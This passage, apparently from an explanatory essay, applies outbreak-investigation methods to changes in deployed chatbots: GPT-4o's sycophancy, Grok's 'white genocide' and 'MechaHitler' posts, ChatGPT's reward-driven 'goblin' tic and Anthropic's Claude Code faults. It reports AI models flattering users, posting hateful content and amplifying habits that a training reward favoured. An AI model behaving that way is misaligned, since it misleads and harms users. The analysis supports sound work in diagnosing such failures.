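A few flattering responses from before 24 April would not have ruled out the update as the cause, because people in the trial had already used it. CDC gives the similar example of a cook who tastes a dish hours before taking it to a picnic and falls ill before the guests. The early responses could also have been part of the baseline, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

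### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, made by xAI, had two episodes in 2025 with much sharper onsets. On Wednesday 14 May, it began answering unrelated questions with comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that didn't mention baseball.

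xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, was that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am "PST". California was on daylight time in May, so taken literally this means 4:15 am local time, an error that would matter on an hourly chart. The company gave no time for the removal. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies, so a count of the surviving posts would be too low.

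The sudden onset suggested a recent change to Grok, but the news might also have prompted more questions about South Africa. The US government had brought a group of white South Africans to the country as refugees that week, and Musk was posting about the subject. The news was a much less likely explanation because Grok also raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. Golbeck had sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide.

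In July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time there were several possible causes. The table lists the events in Pacific time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds a line to Grok's published prompt about politically incorrect claims |
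| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | A code update adds an old set of instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad responses and starts investigating |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |

Sunday's edit was visible to outsiders and looked like an obvious cause, since it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* noted at the time that xAI might also have made unpublished changes. xAI later blamed Monday's code update, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The old instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, adds that no other service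 using xAI's models was affected, which makes a fault in the weights less likely.

Sunday's edit and Monday's update were 31 hours apart. Since Grok usually replies within minutes, hourly rates could probably have shown which change started the main rise, but xAI's statement doesn't include any. However, according to the Daily Dot, users found strange replies dating back to 5 July, before either change. Those might be ordinary background cases, oddities that a strict case definition would exclude, or effects of the improvement Musk had announced on 4 July.

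The removal dates don't establish the cause. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI also deleted the published line on Tuesday. Switching off the bot would have stopped new cases whatever the cause. xAI says it identified the responsible instructions through experiments, so its conclusion doesn't rest on timing alone.

The old instructions were active for about 16 hours. A daily chart in Pacific time would split those hours across two bars. In Eastern time, the update arrived at 2 am on Tuesday, so all of them would fall in one bar. The count probably also depended on users' behaviour, since xAI says it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage".

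A later case had a different exposure. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users who asked for its surname could get "MechaHitler" in reply. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the viral meme. Text on the web can therefore affect a model within days if the model can search for it, though the same text would take months to affect it through training.

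### When two products change in the same week

If Alder and a competitor both start calling people "captain" in the second week of March, the changes may have a common source, even if the companies seem unconnected. In 2026, Grok and several other AI companies had trouble at around the same time, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* identified one data centre in Memphis as the apparent source. That was an outage, but a fault in shared equipment could also alter answers in several products.

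The two products may also have changed independently. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If ten products each had five noticeable changes a year, spread at random, about 22 pairs of changes from different products would fall in the same week each year. The number would be higher if companies released updates around the same conferences or hurried to respond to a competitor's launch.

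Or perhaps neither product changed that week. If a popular post about Alder drew attention to an old behaviour in the competitor, a curve based on complaints would show both behaviours starting in March. Dating the spread of spiral personas from Reddit posts has the same problem. Even a curve from company logs can combine several faults with overlapping onsets.

More precise dates make a coincidence more informative. With the same ten products, two changes would fall in the same hour by chance only about once in eight years. Such coincidences would actually be more frequent, because companies tend to release updates during working hours, but two onsets in the same hour would still be a good reason to ask what equipment or suppliers the products share.

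## Comparing affected and unaffected traffic

Comparing groups can sometimes show which of several simultaneous changes altered a model's behaviour, as long as some of the traffic received one change without the others. Timing couldn't show this when GPT-4o began flattering people. Epidemiologists use two main designs to compare groups. A cohort study compares how often people with and without an exposure fell ill, while a case-control study compares the past exposures of people who fell ill with those of people who didn't.

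### Starting from the exposure

CDC illustrates the cohort design with a salmonella outbreak among guests at a company banquet in Virginia in December 2003. Investigators interviewed 116 guests, of whom 57 were ill, and asked them about nine dishes. For each dish, they calculated the attack rate (the share who fell ill) among guests who had eaten it and among those who had not. These are the figures for beef.

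| | Ill | Not ill | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate beef | 53 | 28 | 65.4% |
| Did not eat beef | 4 | 31 | 11.4% |

The relative risk is the first attack rate divided by the second, or 65.4 ÷ 11.4 = 5.7. A relative risk of 1 would mean that beef had no association with the illness. Investigators need both rates because a high attack rate among people who ate a food can be misleading on its own. For example, 55% of the people who ate the ravioli fell ill, but so did 37% of those who didn't eat it, giving a relative risk of only 1.5.

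CDC also estimates how much of the illness the beef could account for, by asking what would have happened if the beef-eaters had fallen ill at the same rate as everyone else:

share attributable to the exposure = (overall rate − rate among the unexposed) ÷ overall rate

For the beef, this is (49.1 − 11.4) ÷ 49.1, or 76.7%. The true share may be higher, because some guests counted as not eating the beef may have tried a bit of their spouse's.

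A company with complete logs can run the same comparison on a chatbot. It can sort a week's responses by whether a feature such as memory was on, then calculate the rate of the behaviour in each group.

### Starting from the cases

Often nobody has complete logs. The investigators of the Legionnaires' outbreak in Louisiana didn't know how many people in the town used the suspect grocery store, so they couldn't calculate attack rates. They compared odds instead, meaning the number of people with the exposure divided by the number without it. The odds were 25 to 2 among patients and 28 to 26 among the others:

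odds ratio = (25 ÷ 2) ÷ (28 ÷ 26) = 11.6

The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.3 to 78.7, because only two patients had not shopped there.

People often misread an odds ratio as a relative risk, which can be a serious mistake. Jackson and Griffin's *Designing and Conducting Analytic Studies in the Field* describes a hypothetical church dinner at which 20 of the 30 people who ate potato salad get botulism, compared with 5 of the 45 who didn't. The relative risk is 6, but the odds ratio is 16. The two measures are close when the illness is rare, roughly below 5%, and they are practically equal for a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of a chatbot's responses.

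Suppose Alder's company keeps the conversations that users flag and deletes the rest after a day. At the end of March it has 200 confirmed "captain" responses, and in 120 of them the user had the memory feature on. That 60% means little by itself, since 60% of all users might have the feature on. The company needs controls, which here are responses without "captain", saved at random on the same days as the cases. If 50 of 200 controls had memory on, the odds ratio would be (120 ÷ 80) ÷ (50 ÷ 150) = 4.5. Because the habit is rare, the company could conclude that "captain" was about 4.5 times as likely with memory on. (All these numbers are invented.)

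A poor choice of controls can easily invalidate the comparison. Controls should show how common the exposure was in the traffic that produced the cases. If the company took its controls from a programming interface without a memory feature, none of them would have the exposure, and memory would appear to be the cause whatever its real effect. If it used the next response in each case's conversation as the control, every control would have the same memory setting as its case, and the odds ratio would be 1. Jackson and Griffin call this overmatching, and warn that it can happen when investigators recruit patients' friends as controls.

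Outsiders, who have only the screenshots that users post, could try a case-case study. In a listeria outbreak that began in 2014, investigators compared patients who had the outbreak strain with patients who had unrelated strains, and confirmed that caramel apples were the source. The equivalent for Alder would compare posts about "captain" with posts about some other habit. Both groups would consist of people who post about Alder, which removes some of the reporting bias. But if the memory feature caused both habits, the comparison would hide its effect.

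### The goblin investigation, step by step

OpenAI's April 2026 account of ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is a rare published example of such a comparison on a deployed model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. The company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the level didn't look especially alarming at the time.

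Staff and users noticed a much larger rise with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then broke down the traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose the assistant's style. A chart in its account shows how mentions of "goblin" changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

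Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins.

In a botulism outbreak in Illinois, investigators narrowed down the source in steps. According to CDC, one case-control study pointed to a restaurant, a second to a meat and cheese sandwich, and a third to the onions that came with it. OpenAI also had to narrow its search after it linked the goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality, because it still didn't know what about Nerdy caused them. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. But mentions seemed to be increasing with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed.

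In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

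The company retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so the company added the instruction against creatures to Codex. When it searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

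### What the two percentages imply

Of every 1,000 goblin mentions, 667 came from Nerdy and 333 from everything else. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives a relative rate:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78

The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere. The relative risk, which compares how likely responses are to mention goblins at all, may differ because one response can mention them several times. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins did so three times each, and other responses that mentioned them did so only once, the relative risk would be 26.

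If Nerdy's 2.5% of traffic had mentioned creatures at the ordinary rate, it would have produced about 9 mentions instead of 667. The total of 1,000 would have fallen by about 658, or 66%. GPT-5.4 Thinking did mention creatures less after the personality was removed, but OpenAI's text doesn't give the size of the drop.

Neither calculation requires the actual rate of goblins, which the company did not publish. As in a case-control study, we only need to know how common the exposure was among cases and in the traffic that produced them. But the ratio can't show how common the habit was. Nerdy might have produced 78 goblins per million responses and the rest of ChatGPT one per million, or 78 per thousand and one per thousand. The reported rise of 175% has the same limitation.

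OpenAI also gave no counts or per-user figures. ChatGPT has so much traffic that chance probably had little effect on the result. But if a few Nerdy users liked the goblins and encouraged the model to mention them, a handful of long conversations might account for many of the 667 mentions.

### Would an internet trend have spread evenly?

OpenAI argued that if the goblin talk were simply a broad internet trend, it would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument is weak by itself, because a model could pick it up from the internet and use it mainly in playful conversation, as people do.

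Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the blogger's own ChatGPT history contains "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from 23 November 2024 and "goblin" from 27 March 2025. Both dates are well before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before that model. The blogger suspects that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where users call themselves goblins and gremlins. Both sites reportedly made deals in 2024 to supply OpenAI with training data. The creatures seemed to appear in casual chats and never in Codex, which the blogger addresses in an authoritative tone. One person's history can't show how often the words appeared across all users.

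Mentions of goblins rose most in the playful personalities and fell in the businesslike ones. An internet habit that surfaced in casual talk could produce that pattern, but so could a reward for the Nerdy personality, if its effects spread most easily to similar personalities.

The comparison may also be confounded, because people who choose Nerdy may ask different questions. Suppose that 40% of their questions were about fantasy games, compared with 2% of other people's, and that the personality had no effect. If 10% of answers about fantasy games mentioned a goblin and 0.1% of other answers did, the rate would be 4.06% in Nerdy traffic and 0.30% elsewhere, so Nerdy would appear to raise the rate about 14-fold.

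However, this kind of confounding can only raise the ratio so far. In the invented example, confounding alone could not push it above 20, because fantasy questions are 20 times as common in Nerdy traffic. To produce a ratio of 78 if the personality had no effect, fantasy questions would have to be at least 78 times as common, for example 39% of Nerdy questions and 0.5% of the others. Differences in what people asked may well have inflated the figure, but it's hard to believe they explain all of it.

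The change over time makes this even less likely. Users of the Nerdy personality presumably already liked fantasy games when they were using GPT-5.2, yet Nerdy's goblin mentions later rose to about 40 times their earlier level. Unless very different people had started choosing the personality, the model or its instructions must have changed.

The reward audit addresses the objection more directly because both answers in each comparison were attempts at the same task, so differences between users' questions can't explain why one scored higher. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences in score were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, and less often with more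 datasets.

The audit can't show that the reward favoured goblins as such. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was designed to favour playfulness. Goblins would have become more common in either case, but if the reward was responding to playfulness, filtering out creature words wouldn't prevent it from encouraging another tic.

The audit also does not rule out the internet as the original source of the goblins. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces from time to time, so the model must have occasionally mentioned goblins beforehand. Perhaps it learned to do so from Tumblr posts, and the reward then made the mentions more frequent.

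### Exposure in training and exposure at use

The comparison by personality counts a response as exposed if the user had selected Nerdy, which makes 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses unexposed. But training with the Nerdy reward had changed the model's weights, and the same weights could be used to answer people who had never selected that personality. Those users would be exposed but counted as unexposed, like the banquet guests who tasted their spouse's beef.

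OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was absent. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. An investigator who looked only at users' settings would have found no exposed traffic for GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks later training may have spread the habit by reusing answers that earlier models had written.

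The line listing therefore needs one column for the settings active when the model answered and another for the rewards, example answers and prompts used to train the snapshot. Users can often report their settings, but only the company can supply the training details. This table sorts the goblin traffic by both exposures.

| | Nerdy prompt active | Nerdy prompt not active |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins encouraged in training | Nerdy responses from GPT-5.4 | Other responses from GPT-5.4, and all responses from GPT-5.5 |
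| Same model without that training | No published figures | No published figures |

The ratio of 78 compares the Nerdy and other responses in the top row, which come from GPT-5.4, a model that training had already affected. This assumes that most of the traffic behind the ratio came from that model. The 66% figure estimates the share of mentions that retiring the Nerdy personality would remove. Never using the reward might have prevented more, because the reward probably contributed to mentions in other traffic too.

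In the chart, mentions under the default personality rose by 64% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so about 39% of the later mentions (0.64 ÷ 1.64) were in excess of the earlier rate. If all the non-Nerdy traffic had followed the same pattern, roughly 130 of its 333 mentions would be in excess. The number caused by the training could be lower, because some of the excess may have had other causes, or higher, because the same training may already have produced some goblin mentions in GPT-5.2.

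When everyone has been exposed, Jackson and Griffin suggest looking for differences in the timing, place or dose of the exposure. If the exposure is training, the dose is the amount of training the model has had. OpenAI in effect compared doses when it measured mentions over the course of training, which it couldn't do by comparing personalities.

If mentions rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, the ratio between the two rates should stay the same. But in ChatGPT's real traffic, the ratio of Nerdy's rate to the default personality's grew about 24-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't explain this discrepancy in the text or say which model's training it tracked. The tracked run may have covered only part of the period, or OpenAI may have changed the Nerdy prompt between versions. The transfer is probably real, but its size in everyday use is uncertain.

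### Why a habit stays in one personality or spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected answers to ordinary requests, all of the answers containing the word "goblin", and trained copies of the models on them, each under one fixed system prompt. One prompt was the opening line of the real Nerdy prompt, and others asked the model to be, for example, an angel or a merchant. The researchers then counted mentions of goblins under each copy's training prompt and under prompts it had not seen.

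| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt first, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |

A goblin habit learned under a persona prompt almost never appeared under other prompts, unless the model had already learned it with no system prompt. That earlier training alone produced a rate of 46.4% under the other prompts. Adding the persona training raised the rate by about 22 points, to 68.0%, even though persona training alone left it close to zero.

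Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences all the others. In their account, the effects of training spread widely when it changes the default, but stay local when the model is trained under a very different persona. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from the default, then compared that distance with how contained the trained behaviour was. Prompts further from the default generally kept the behaviour more contained. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, though its strength varied between behaviours.

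On this account, the Nerdy reward might have affected only Nerdy chats if ordinary ChatGPT had not been mentioning goblins too. Ace Linguist's chats suggest that it was, which could help explain why the habit spread. This is speculative, because Zhao and colleagues trained small models on finished answers in their goblin experiments, while OpenAI trained far larger ones with a reward.

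## When several faults look like one decline

The word "goblin" is easy to count, so OpenAI could compare how often each personality used it. A complaint that an assistant "has got worse" is much less helpful, because it may refer to any of several behaviours with separate causes. If those causes overlap in time, the complaints can look like one long decline.

Suppose users send Alder's company three kinds of complaint: that Alder's answers are shallow, that it forgets what it was doing, and that it is too curt. The company normally gets ten of each a week. Then one fault makes answers shallow in weeks 2 to 5, another makes Alder forgetful in weeks 4 to 6, and a third makes it curt in weeks 6 and 7. (These figures are invented.)

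| Week | Shallow | Forgetful | Curt | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Each kind of complaint, plotted separately, has the box shape of a single source, with its own start and end. The total climbs, levels off and falls, much like the curve for the contaminated peanut butter, so someone who saw only the total might look for one change in week 4 that explained all the complaints. The faults may also affect different users. If the forgetfulness affected only people with the memory feature on, two users could disagree about whether Alder had changed and both be right.

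### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Dates | Models | What changed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
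| 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A new instruction limited the length of the model's text | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users saw a dialog box about the change and could switch back, but most stayed on medium.

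Anthropic made the second change to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of its reasons as it worked. The deletions also forced the servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

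The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model normally passes 70% of its test tasks, a company would need about 3,800 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%.

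Anthropic added the instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7, so people who switched models that day got both changes at once. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the instruction, so their sessions are better for studying its effect.

The end date of the first fault depends on the user's subscription. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the 7 April release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid by usage or through another company's cloud. The changelog does not list the individual plans, Pro and Max, for that release. Version 2.1.117 restored high effort for those plans, according to Anthropic's release notes, and Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) also includes the change. That was one version after the release that Anthropic said had resolved all three issues.

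Those two weeks matter because, according to the dates in the table, no fault was active from 11 to 15 April. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers were complaining of a recent decline. Pro and Max subscribers may still have been on medium effort. Complaints from Team or Enterprise customers about new problems in that period would need another explanation, such as not having updated the program yet.

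Fortune's article also connected the complaints to the lower effort setting alone. That was a real fault, and an investigator could easily have stopped there, but Anthropic had fixed a second fault, a reasoning bug, four days before the article. An outsider would not have found it in the changelog, because the entry for that release lists dozens of fixes but omits this one.

### Why the faults were hard to find

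Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first they were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. The company's tests and its staff's use of Claude Code didn't reproduce the problems. Some staff were using builds for testing new features, which differed from the public version.

The reasoning bug was especially hard to find. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that opened a new session and finished in ten minutes could not trigger it. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. Anthropic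 took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

If the display change also suppressed the bug for ordinary users, the bug can explain only a minority of complaints about command-line sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the bug affected.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was an easier task than the original investigation because the company already knew which change to check.

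### The API as a comparison group

Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected. Claude Code reaches the models through the API, but adds its own system prompt, effort setting and record of the session. If a program that calls the API directly, without those additions, gets answers as good as before, the weights and servers are probably fine and the fault is more likely to be in the harness. All three faults were in what Claude Code added to its requests.

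This comparison works only if investigators group requests by whether they went through Claude Code. Some people use Claude Code with an API key and pay by usage, and the changelog shows that they had been on medium effort too. An investigator who sorted customers by how they paid would have put these exposed people in the unexposed group.

API customers may also give the model different tasks, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it ruled out a fault in the API. The cleanest check would be to send identical requests, including settings and history, directly to the API on dates before and after the complaints began, then apply one of the tests for matching outputs.

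### The serving faults of August and September 2025

The earlier Claude episode affected API users too, because all three faults were in the infrastructure that served the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them as follows.

- From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally produced text that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
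- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token. It affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

A Sonnet 4 user in the last days of August could therefore have encountered any of the three faults. The routing error by itself affected platforms very differently.

| Group | Share sent to the wrong servers |
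|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, at first | About 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, 27 August–16 September | Less than 0.0004% |
| Claude Code users with at least one such request | About 30% |

The last figure is much higher than the others partly because it counts users, not requests, over the whole period.

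The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong type of server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 16% of the requests, or 8,000, go to the wrong servers. If every request were routed independently, nearly every user would be affected, with about eight misrouted requests each. If each user instead stayed on one type of server, 160 users would have all 50 requests misrouted and the other 840 would have none. The real system was somewhere in between, which explains why some users saw constant failure while others saw nothing wrong.

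Sticky routing can distort test results in the same way. In the extreme version of this example, a long evaluation run as one session would have an 84% chance of missing the fault. Investigators should therefore start many separate sessions and count affected users as well as affected requests.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. Anthropic's incident log listed two faults on 9 September, and its postmortem eight days later listed three.

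### Sorting complaints before looking for a cause

Investigators could have used the stray Thai characters to separate one fault from the others almost immediately. Complaints about them should have started on 25 August and come only from Anthropic's own platform, since that fault didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. A general count of "bad answers" would have hidden both the start date and the platform. The following procedure is a proposal based on the two episodes.

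1. Replace "worse" with symptoms that two readers would recognise, such as editing a file without reading it, repeating a finished step or switching language. Write the categories before looking at the list of recent changes.
2. For each case, record the product, its version, the model, the platform, the user's settings and the time of onset. Include the state of the session, such as whether it had been idle.
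3. Draw a separate onset curve for each symptom, and then for each product and version.
4. Match each rise with changes that reached the affected group at the right time.
5. Estimate how many complaints each suspected fault explains, after subtracting the usual number.
6. Investigate whatever is left over as a possible further fault.

In the Alder example, the company received 450 complaints in eight weeks, 210 more than the 240 it would normally have expected. Shallow answers account for 80 of the excess complaints, forgetfulness for 90 and curtness for 40. If the company had found only the fault behind the shallow answers, it would still have had 130 excess complaints to explain.

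In practice, different faults can cause the same symptom. A model that reasons less and a model that has lost its earlier reasoning may both edit a file without checking it. A session's settings can help to tell such faults apart. The first two Claude Code faults were both active between 26 March and 7 April, but a given session could have had one, both or neither.

| | Never idle for an hour | Resumed after an hour idle |
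|---|---|---|
| User had chosen high effort | Neither fault | Lost reasoning |
| Default medium effort | Less reasoning | Both faults |

Comparing the rows would estimate the effect of effort, and comparing the columns the effect of the bug. Resumed sessions may involve longer and harder work, so investigators should also compare each column with similar sessions from before 26 March. Splitting the cases much further would risk the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

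### Users who doubted the explanation

Some users didn't believe that Anthropic had found every fault. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes one who still found the product "barely usable". Others suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but said that the problems had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models.

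The best evidence for a cause missing from Anthropic's list comes from one user's logs. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and counted how many files the model read for each edit. The ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first fault on the list. By the week of 30 March it was 1.6.

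The logs come from one heavy user's projects, most of those from January were lost, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. The user also began running many more agents at once in early March, which could have contributed to the later figures but came too late to explain the February decline. A change in the kind of work or in the model could explain the February decline.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, mentioned another change made at roughly the right time. On 9 February, the newly released Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny later examined five conversations from another user, whose effort setting was high throughout. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the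 user reported similar problems after doing so. Adaptive thinking is therefore a plausible fourth cause, but the evidence is mixed, and Anthropic's account of the three faults doesn't discuss it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports that Reddit users said Claude Code was using the cheaper Haiku model for subtasks more often than they expected, and that one user found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

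Other figures in the dispute are easy to overinterpret. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one of the three faults on one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so the tests don't show a meaningful decline.

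Each doubt would need different data to settle it.

| Suspicion | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy | Reasoning per request by hour and server load, for the same model, task and effort setting |
| Adaptive thinking causes errors | Error rates in sessions randomly assigned to have it on or off |
| Claude Code uses Haiku too often | The model that handled each subtask, with failure rates by date |
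| The brevity instruction is still there | A dated copy of the full system prompt for every version |

The logs provide only weak evidence about whether Anthropic rationed computing power. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was higher during American working hours than off-peak, the opposite of what many users suspected, but it also varied a lot from hour to hour. Even good data on server load wouldn't show why Anthropic lowered the default effort, since a lower setting saves computing power whatever the motive.

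Anthropic could test whether the three faults explain the whole decline by publishing weekly failure rates since January for sessions that none of the faults affected. Before 16 April, these would be sessions on high effort that had never been idle for an hour. If their failure rate stayed flat on similar tasks, the three faults are probably the full explanation. If it rose in mid-February, as seems likely from the logs, Anthropic has at least one more cause to find.

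## Shared training data as a confounder

The complaints about Claude Code had at least three causes, although they seemed to have one. Investigators can make the opposite mistake with complaints about several companies' models, treating observations as separate when they have a single origin. Suppose that Alder and two invented competitors, Birch and Cedar, all call people "captain". If all three learned the habit from the same online pirate forum, Birch and Cedar add little to the evidence from Alder.

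Shared training data can also make investigators blame the wrong exposure. A confounder is a third factor linked to both the suspected exposure and the behaviour, so the two seem related even if neither affects the other. A confounder led epidemiologists to a costly mistake in the summer of 2008.

### Tomatoes and peppers

In May 2008, New Mexico's health department told CDC about a cluster of infections with an uncommon type of salmonella, Saintpaul. The outbreak grew to 1,500 confirmed cases in 43 states, according to *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011).

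The first case-control study began on 26 May. CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008) reports that 88% of patients had recently eaten raw tomatoes, compared with 64% of healthy people. After adjustment for eating tortillas, the odds ratio was 5.6 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 30.3). Salsa and guacamole showed no clear association with illness. On 7 June, the government warned the whole country about certain raw tomatoes.

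The investigators had not asked about jalapeño or serrano peppers in the study. Of the 19 patients they had interviewed to decide what to ask, only five remembered eating any pepper other than a bell pepper. Some patients probably didn't know they had eaten one. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) later compared patients' answers with a restaurant's recipes and found that two patients who had denied eating raw jalapeños had eaten them in salsa.

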